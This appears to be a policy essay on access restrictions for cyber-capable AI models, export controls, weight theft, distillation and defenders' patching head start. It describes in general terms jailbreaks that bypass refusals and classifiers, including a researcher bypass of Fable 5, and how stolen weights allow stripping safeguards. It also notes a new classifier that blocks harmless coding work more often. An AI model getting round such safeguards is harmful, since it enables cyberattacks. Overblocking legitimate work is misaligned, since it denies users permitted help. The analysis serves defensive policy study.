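| The software that directs the model | Nobody | Never | Some saved work for anyone who has a capable model |
| The training method | Nobody | Never | Years of use for anyone with enough computing power |
| The weights | Nobody | Never | The whole capability, without the safeguards |

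### What somebody can still revoke

A stolen access key meets all three conditions for replacement because the host can watch how the thief uses it, give the owner a new one, and disable the old one everywhere at once. *Policy Pulse* describes Anthropic's review of 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used Anthropic's models to write malware. The bans ended their access, but the malware still exists, and a banned user can try to open another account.

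Safeguards are harder to repair. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and also runs classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block harmful answers. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past these defences. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one kind of behaviour, much as an exploit uses one flaw. Anthropic can train a classifier to recognise the jailbreak, and users have nothing to install, so there is no patch gap.

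A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, so it is closer to a technique. Someone who understands why it works may find a new version after the host blocks the first. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but it thinks people will probably find universal jailbreaks eventually. It is drafting a scale of jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scale is based on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could obtain it.

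The list of flaws is an ordinary stockpile, except that a model can add to it much faster than people can. The organisations that use the model can limit the damage from a leak if each stores only the flaws in its own products. A thief who breaks into one organisation then gets only a small part of the list.

### What nobody can revoke

The software that directs the model may be the least valuable part to steal. Mosk reports that Mythos Preview needs only a short instruction and access to a program. A competent programmer could rebuild software that provides just those two things. Elaborate software that gets good results from a weaker model would be a bigger loss.

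The training method is a durable secret, like fuzzing in the earlier example, but it may not be specific to hacking. Mosk notes that Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview to find flaws, and that the ability came from better reasoning about code and greater autonomy. Every major AI company is trying to improve both, so a rival might reach the same ability without stealing the method. A thief would still need an enormous number of specialised chips to use it.

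Someone who steals a model's weights doesn't have to pay to train it. Running a large model still takes expensive computers, though far fewer than training it did. The company doesn't see what the thief asks the model. He can leave out the classifiers, because they are separate systems, and weaken the model's own refusals with further training.

A hosted model is in effect a technique offered as a service. Customers get the results without learning the method, as the FBI did when it paid to have an iPhone unlocked in 2016. The owner can therefore take the capability back by ending access, which it could not do if customers had learned the method. Anthropic loses that power only if the weights leave its control or if someone learns enough from the model's answers to build a substitute.

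### Restricting who can use a model

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it would not make the model generally available. According to Mosk, it gave access to twelve launch partners, including itself, and to more than 40 other organisations, for defensive work on their own software and on open-source projects. In June it extended access to organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's terms already barred companies based in China or Russia, or majority-owned by entities there. Independent researchers who report flaws for bounties did not get access either.

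Anthropic offered its next models at two levels of access. On 9 June it released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-6 Astra in September. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, while a small group of vetted testers can use the model's full cyber capabilities. A company can move a customer between levels without changing the weights.

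Each approved organisation could also leak access to the model. If each of 150 organisations had a hypothetical 1% chance per year of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one doing so within a year would be about 78%. The people who can reach the model are also hard to count. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's advice to companies, warns that companies may have built a model into internal tools, automated agents and sales platforms, so that contractors and foreign affiliates use it indirectly.

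A leak of access is tolerable if the host notices it, because the host can close the account. Giving partners the weights is much riskier. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them online. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but it could not delete the copies people had already downloaded.

### The June 2026 suspension

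On 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the American government used export controls to restrict both. The order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, quoted in The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. The requirement covered foreigners working for Anthropic in the United States.

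According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so that night it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, leaving its other models available. Defenders using Mythos 5 therefore lost access, as did any attackers who had found a way to misuse Fable 5.

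The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic says the researchers got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic repeated the test, every other model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, which Lutnick had no power to switch off.

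If those tests are right, the suspension took almost nothing away from attackers. Anthropic had an interest in that result, though, and the government has not published its own evaluation. Officials may also have worried more about what the next bypass might reveal than about what this one did, since Fable 5 has the same abilities as Mythos 5 behind its safeguards. An official told Axios (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026) that the government had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success, and wanted the model locked down until it had strengthened its own systems.

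The letter relied on two powers described in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department tell a particular company that it needs a licence because an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Just Security notes that the department had often sent such private letters to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

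The law firm doubted that either power covered the order. The military-intelligence rule concerns specific countries, including China and Russia, but the order applied to foreigners from every country. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would be unnecessary if the department already had that power.

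Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes a distinction close to the one between a service and a technique. Someone who receives a model's weights has probably received controlled technology, but someone who sends a question and reads the answer never sees the weights or the source code. Export regulations also exempt widely available software, so they are of little use once somebody has published a model's weights.

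On 26 June, in the first of two steps to restore access, Commerce let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained restricted. The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

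On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports from his letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on procedures for these and future models. Under the letter's terms, Lutnick could restore the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed.

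Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also interrupts harmless coding and debugging work more often. A customer that had sued over the order dropped its case because access had returned, before a court could rule on the government's powers.

The government can probably use the same threat again. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, head of the department's export-control bureau, told Congress that no review by other agencies had been necessary. He added that AI companies now knew the bureau could limit the spread of their models if they did not cooperate voluntarily. But this power works only through a company that controls access. Anyone who had stolen the weights before 12 June could have kept using the model while Anthropic's customers could not.

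### Keeping the weights from thieves

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, is the usual starting point for judging how well a company protects its models. It identifies 38 kinds of attack that could lead to theft and describes five levels of security, each meant to withstand a stronger attacker than the last.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
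| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateurs | Days of work, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A capable professional | Weeks of work, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experts for several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies in their ordinary operations | 100 experts for a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, for a top priority | 1,000 experts for years, up to $1 billion |

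Nevo and colleagues thought companies would need help from national security agencies to reach the highest level. In May 2025 Anthropic announced protections that it considered adequate against criminal groups and most insiders, which is close to RAND's third level. It did not claim they would stop a state that targeted the company specifically, or an insider with special access. Its security may have improved since, but these protections were not built to stop the states with the most to gain from a model like Mythos 5.

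Weights are easier to protect than exploits in one way, because they are much larger. An exploit fits in an email, whereas the weights of a large model might take up a terabyte. If the company limits traffic out of its servers to one megabyte a second, copying a terabyte takes more than 11 days, which gives the security team time to notice. Limiting outbound traffic is one of the protections Anthropic adopted in 2025. It does not help against someone who can carry a storage device out of the building, as Peter Williams did with Trenchant's exploits.

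A company that doesn't detect the theft of its model's weights as it happens may not learn of it for years. The leaked NSA tools that Chinese groups used became known only after someone else published or analysed them. A thief with stolen weights has even less reason to reveal himself, since he can use the exploits the model writes without showing anyone the model.

### Copying abilities from answers

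A developer can copy part of a model's ability without access to its weights by sending it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers, a method called distillation. According to the Harvard Law Review, Anthropic has repeatedly accused foreign AI companies, including DeepSeek, of doing this with its models. The company hosting the model can look for suspicious patterns of questions and close the accounts sending them, but the developer keeps the answers already collected and the model trained on them.

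Limiting access to Mythos 5 makes such copying harder because fewer people can query it. Fable 5's safeguards should also keep most offensive answers out of the data a copier collects. But if Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws came from reasoning well about code, a model trained on Fable 5's answers to ordinary programming questions could pick up some of that ability even with dangerous answers blocked. How much it would pick up is an empirical question.

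The government could defend its legal position by arguing that distillation makes access to a model as good as having the technology itself. The essay in the Harvard Law Review replies that people can also, with much effort, reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the regulations do not treat showing a foreigner the program as an export of its source code. That is a reasonable reading of the rules, but a company deciding whom to serve has more reason to worry, because distillation may be much cheaper than developing a comparable model independently, even if it is laborious and gives an inferior copy.

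### Do stolen weights lose their value?

Better models eventually make a stolen one less attractive. Less than five months after LLaMA's weights leaked, Meta published a better model, Llama 2, and few people still had a reason to want the old weights. Anthropic warned in June 2026 that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months, and that some might release them without safeguards. A thief would gain little from stealing Mythos's weights if he could soon download a model just as good.

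But this makes the theft matter less only because other attackers have caught up, which does not restore anyone's protection. An old model can still find the same flaws that it could on the day of the theft, and it becomes less dangerous only as people fix them.

Patching makes a stolen list of flaws less useful faster than it does stolen model weights. Suppose a model can find 1,000 flaws in the software a country depends on. Each year defenders remove half of those that remain, and developers then add 50 new ones that the model could find. After five years, a thief who stole only the list has 31 unpatched flaws, while one who stole the weights can find 128, including 97 that did not exist at the time of the theft. At these rates, the number the model can find never falls below 100.

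If developers search new code with a better model before releasing it, and this cuts the new flaws to five a year, the thief with the weights can find only 41 flaws after five years, three-quarters of them old. Stolen weights should therefore lose value quickly against browsers and operating systems, whose developers can afford constant searching, but stay useful for longer against old equipment, neglected open-source projects and private software that nobody else examines. The thief can also improve his copy with further training or better software to direct it.

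A company that discovers its model has been stolen can run its own copy on the most important software and report the flaws it finds, much as the NSA warned Microsoft about EternalBlue. This helps because the thief's copy is likely to find many of the same flaws. In the original example, 550 flaws remain a year after the theft. If the company's reports helped defenders remove 80% of the old flaws that year instead of half, 250 would remain.

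## How much time does restricted access to such AI systems give defenders?

Restricting access to the most capable AI models seems to give defenders about four to seven months before anyone can download a comparable one, although the lag may turn out to be longer for Mythos Preview. Large software companies used their head start in 2026 to find and fix far more flaws than before, but by November open-source projects had patched only about an eighth of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

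Restricted release works like an embargo on a technique. No patch can make a flaw-finding model harmless, so defenders with early access have to find and fix as many flaws as they can before attackers get a similar model. The benefit depends on how long attackers take to get one and how fast defenders can fix flaws.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

The restriction stops working once somebody releases an equally capable open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models, estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two leading open-weight models were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the lag had been six to ten months.

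AISI first gave the models 70 short tasks, such as exploiting a flaw or working out what a finished program does. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model released five months before it.

The models also had to attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model nearly seven months older, at an estimated cost of $46 per attempt.

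AISI warns that these results don't predict how soon an open-weight model will match Mythos Preview. Both open-weight models matched systems from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps AISI had measured. AISI may also have slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to maximize their performance. Nobody was defending the simulated network, which made the attack easier than a real one.

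AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, then tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts. According to Mosk, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released five months before Kimi K3, had averaged 16 steps, and Mythos Preview had averaged 22. Kimi K3 was much further behind at writing exploits. Given 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it never managed to run code of its choice, whereas the leading American models did so for about 20. Moonshot has since published the model's weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

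If the usual lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model would have matched it between August and November 2026. No public test seems to have shown one doing so.

Similar abilities became available behind safeguards much sooner. OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. On a set of 898 real flaws that Mosk cites, GPT-5.5 wrote working exploits for 120 and Mythos Preview for 157. The public version of GPT-5.5 restricts such work, so an attacker would need to get around its safeguards. Defenders' head start is therefore shorter against attackers who are good at jailbreaking than against those who have to wait for open weights.

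### Do cheaper models find the same flaws?

If cheap models could already do what Mythos Preview did, restricting access to it would have given defenders no extra time. Stanislav Fort, whose company AISLE sells a competing system, argues that much of the ability to find flaws was already widely available. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he gave eight small or cheap models the function containing the 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw, without the surrounding code. All eight found the flaw.

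The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder because it depends on how the program compares very large numbers. One open-weight model worked out the whole attack, while another classified the code as safe. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that another team, Vidoc, reproduced the flaw with Opus 4.6 in all three runs, but GPT-5.4 missed it every time.

The main reply is that Fort's models had far less to do. As *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out, they knew which code to look at and had hints about what to look for. Fort himself says that his tests don't show that small models can find and exploit the FreeBSD flaw unaided. Carlini and colleagues' costs for OpenBSD give some idea of the difference. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but they couldn't know in advance which run would succeed, and the whole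 search of about 1,000 runs cost just under $20,000. (It also turned up several dozen other findings.)

A model that searches a whole program must also avoid false alarms. Suppose ten of a program's 10,000 functions contain a flaw. A model that flags all ten and wrongly flags 10% of the others produces about 1,000 false alarms, so only about one alert in 100 is real. When Fort gave six of the models the patched FreeBSD function three times each, they wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs. Ordinary code should cause fewer false alarms than a function that was flawed until recently, but the test shows why finding a flaw in a preselected function is weak evidence that a model can search a whole program.

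AISLE then tried a wider search. In *System Over Model*, AISLE says its software found the FreeBSD flaw again with small models and no hand-picked code, along with new flaws that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. AISLE claims only candidate flaws in OpenBSD. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran the same software on about 50 files with two open-weight models. Both seemed at first to miss the FreeBSD flaw, though a rerun complicated that result. In APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), another researcher says he replicated such findings by directing ordinary commercial models with his own software.

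These tests suggest that the restriction gave defenders little extra time on simple flaws like the FreeBSD one, probably more on subtle flaws, and probably the most on exploits. For example, the full FreeBSD exploit needed over 1,000 bytes, but the flaw let an attacker send only about 304 at a time, so Mythos Preview split the exploit across 15 requests. None of Fort's models proposed this. Several proposed shorter exploits or other ways around the limit, but Fort did not test whether those would work.

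### Project Glasswing

Anthropic released Mythos Preview to a restricted group of organisations under the name Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Microsoft, Google, Apple, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Mosk reports that Anthropic offered credits worth as much as $100 million for using the model, and pledged to donate $4 million to groups that work on the security of open-source software. Many partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement on 7 April 2026, so their head start began in March. IBM joined in May, and in June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations, which it did not name.

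Mosk measured what the partners did with their head start by comparing 13 of them, including IBM and Anthropic itself, with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic's terms barred throughout. He counted the flaws that became public in each firm's products every month from October 2025 to September 2026, and estimated

$$\log(1 + N_{it}) = \alpha_i + \delta_t + \beta\,G_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

$N_{it}$ is the number of flaws in firm $i$'s products disclosed in month $t$. $\alpha_i$ accounts for each firm's usual level, and $\delta_t$ for anything that affected all firms that month. $G_{it}$ is 1 once a firm has access and 0 before, $\beta$ measures the extra growth that came with access, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the unexplained variation. Logarithms make this a comparison of growth rates, so it doesn't matter that Microsoft always discloses more flaws than a small router maker. For example, if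 disclosures grew by 20% at the Chinese firms and by 164% at the partners, access would have multiplied the partners' disclosures by $2.64/1.2 = 2.2$.

That is about what Mosk found. He estimates $\beta$ at 0.784, and $e^{0.784}$ is about 2.2, so disclosures more than doubled, with each firm disclosing about 36 more flaws per month than the usual 29. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose by a factor of about two and a half. The same comparison for a year earlier, when there was no such model, showed no effect.

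Most of the extra flaws seem to have been new discoveries. The median time between a firm reserving a CVE identifier and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22, whereas a release of old reports would have lengthened it. Staff at the average partner found about 32 of the flaws it published each month, up from four. Vendors also took no longer than before to fix flaws that outsiders reported through ZDI.

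### Did attackers lose anything?

The share of the partners' flaws that attackers exploited before disclosure or within a month after it fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms, about two-thirds of the earlier rate of 1.4%. But Mosk found no change in the number of exploited flaws when comparing the partners with other large firms outside China.

The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploit can fall because firms disclose more flaws that attackers weren't using. Suppose attackers exploit five of 380 flaws disclosed in a month, or 1.3%. If the firms then disclose 830 flaws and attackers still exploit five, the share falls to 0.6%. Mosk calls the decline "suggestive rather than established", and his counts are too small to rule out a moderate change in attacks in either direction.

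The extra fixes may still help. Before the launch, attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September, so any benefit should appear later. The fixes will matter most once attackers have models that could have found the same flaws.

### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic chose some of the world's largest software producers as partners. These firms have large security teams and might have found more flaws in 2026 even without access. When Mosk compared them with 26 large firms outside China, the rise was only about 40%. However, that comparison ends in May because some of those firms may have gained access in June. The partners' lead over the Chinese firms was also fairly small in those first two months, so the results of the two comparisons are closer than they appear.

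Other companies also started finding more flaws. Oracle, which was not a launch partner, went from about 28 disclosed flaws a month to over 700 from June on. It may have gained access then or used other tools. The partners also received credits to spend on searching, so the estimate includes the effects of both more searching and a better model.

The Chinese firms follow different disclosure rules, and outside researchers obtain many of the CVE identifiers for their products. These differences matter only if they changed around April 2026, and Mosk found no sign that they did. Late detection is a more serious problem for the results on attacks. Outsiders notice exploitation of the Chinese firms' products a median of 175 days after disclosure, whereas the first evidence for the partners' products typically appears on the day of disclosure. In the main study period, only eight flaws in the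 Chinese firms' products counted as exploited within three months, compared with 59 in the partners' products.

Mosk also has no data on whether users installed the patches. His results therefore show that vendors found and fixed more flaws, which is necessary for safer computers. They don't show how much safer anyone became.

### Many findings, few patches

Anthropic runs its own search of open-source software, and its count on 2 November 2026 shows how much less gets fixed than found.

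| Stage | Findings |
| --- | --- |
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

The first number is a count of candidates, meaning any crashes or suspected flaws that a model produced, before anyone has checked them (Anthropic). Outside firms confirmed 94% of the candidates they reviewed, but Anthropic sends them the most serious findings first, so the rate for the rest could be lower. The reported findings include 3,225 that Anthropic sent to maintainers without outside review, and some of those may be false alarms.

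Fixes lag behind discovery because people still do most of the work after a model finds a flaw. Someone at one of six outside firms has to reproduce the flaw, judge how serious it is and write a report. Anthropic calls this review the rate-limiting step and says that many confirmed flaws have yet to be reported. Skipping the review sends reports out sooner, but maintainers then have to do the checking themselves, as well as write and release a patch that doesn't break anything else.

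Few flaws have been patched partly because some reports arrived recently and maintainers reasonably decide not to fix some flaws, for example because an attacker can't normally reach the code. But the pace is slow even allowing for this. In May Anthropic counted 75 patches, including only those for serious flaws. Even if no other flaws had been patched by then, maintainers have since patched only about 100 a month, or 2% of all those reported. At that pace, patching the remaining 4,458 would take nearly four years.

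The next table shows the share of known flaws that defenders would fix during a head start, depending on what share of the remaining flaws they fix each month. The monthly rate in the first row is close to the open-source pace, and the other two rates are invented.

| Fixed each month | After 4 months | After 7 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 8% | 13% |
| 10% | 34% | 52% |
| 30% | 76% | 92% |

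If defenders fix 2% of the remaining flaws each month, the slowest pace, three more months of restricted access raise the share fixed by only five percentage points. Fixing 10% a month instead raises it by 26 points within the first four months. These figures count all flaws equally, so defenders can reduce the danger faster than the figures suggest by fixing the most dangerous flaws first. For open-source software, money for maintainers might help more than a longer head start. Anthropic committed up to 25 times as much in credits as in donations, although partners can also use the credits to write and test patches.

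Mosk's finding that vendors kept up is consistent with this. Large companies, unlike volunteers, can assign more staff to fixing flaws, and the public records he used cover only disclosed flaws. Anthropic said in May that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month and had not yet disclosed most of them. Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month across all 13 firms, so the partners may have had a backlog too.

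### Who is left out

Mosk compares the exclusion of Chinese and Russian firms to an export control, since a private company's rules now influence which countries' software is secure. The exclusion also puts people in other countries at risk, because many of the exploited flaws in Chinese products are in routers and cameras, which attackers hijack in large numbers and can use to attack others.

On the other hand, access would give Chinese firms a tool for attack as well as defence, and China's two-day rule would require them to tell the government about any flaws they found in their own products. Anthropic could instead search widely used Chinese products itself and report the flaws to the makers without giving them access to the model, but the Chinese government would still receive the reports.

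Small organisations in permitted countries were mostly left out as well. They could not rely on the partners to warn them, because Glasswing's original terms required partners to keep their findings inside the programme. Anthropic said partners had asked for this because they feared that sensitive findings would leak and that attackers would target them for taking part. According to Quartz, Anthropic changed the terms in May 2026 to let partners share findings, tools and code with regulators, maintainers and the public, as long as they followed responsible-disclosure norms. The change came amid pressure from lawmakers, including Representative Josh Gottheimer, who wrote that no contract should stop anyone from warning others about urgent risks.

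Sharing findings helps a community bank that uses the same software as a large bank, and large banks have passed findings on to smaller ones. It helps a small software company much less if no partner has a reason to search that company's code. Such a company needs access to a capable model or someone willing to run one for it.

Independent researchers had to compete with the partners' model without access to it. Mosk found that after the launch, researchers who had worked only on the partners' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code than researchers who had never worked on it. They also reported about two and a half times as many flaws in the products of other companies outside China. Part of the drop may reflect an earlier trend. If the shift is real, companies without access gained some help from people who had previously searched Microsoft's or Google's code.

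Fort argues that defenders should use widely available models instead of waiting for a restricted one. He says that tying defence to Mythos discourages organisations from using the tools they already have and makes everyone depend on a single supplier. The suspension of Anthropic's models in June showed the risk of such dependence. Open-weight models avoid this risk because nobody can switch them off, and a company can run one without sending its code to anyone else. In a later essay, *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort says that the defensive capability was "never locked inside Mythos in the first place."

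If he is right, restricting access protects less than Anthropic hopes, but people without access also lose less. His evidence is strongest for finding flaws, which is mostly what defenders need, and weakest for writing exploits, where keeping a model from attackers matters most. It supports giving defenders the cheaper models now, but it is a poor argument for publishing the weights of the best ones.

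The slow pace of patching also counts against releasing everything at once. More people searching the same open-source projects would mostly send more reports to maintainers who are already behind, while attackers could use the model immediately. Small software companies, however, can fix the flaws they find in their own products, so giving more of them supervised access would increase the number of people fixing flaws as well as finding them. It would also somewhat increase the risk that one of these companies lets an attacker in.
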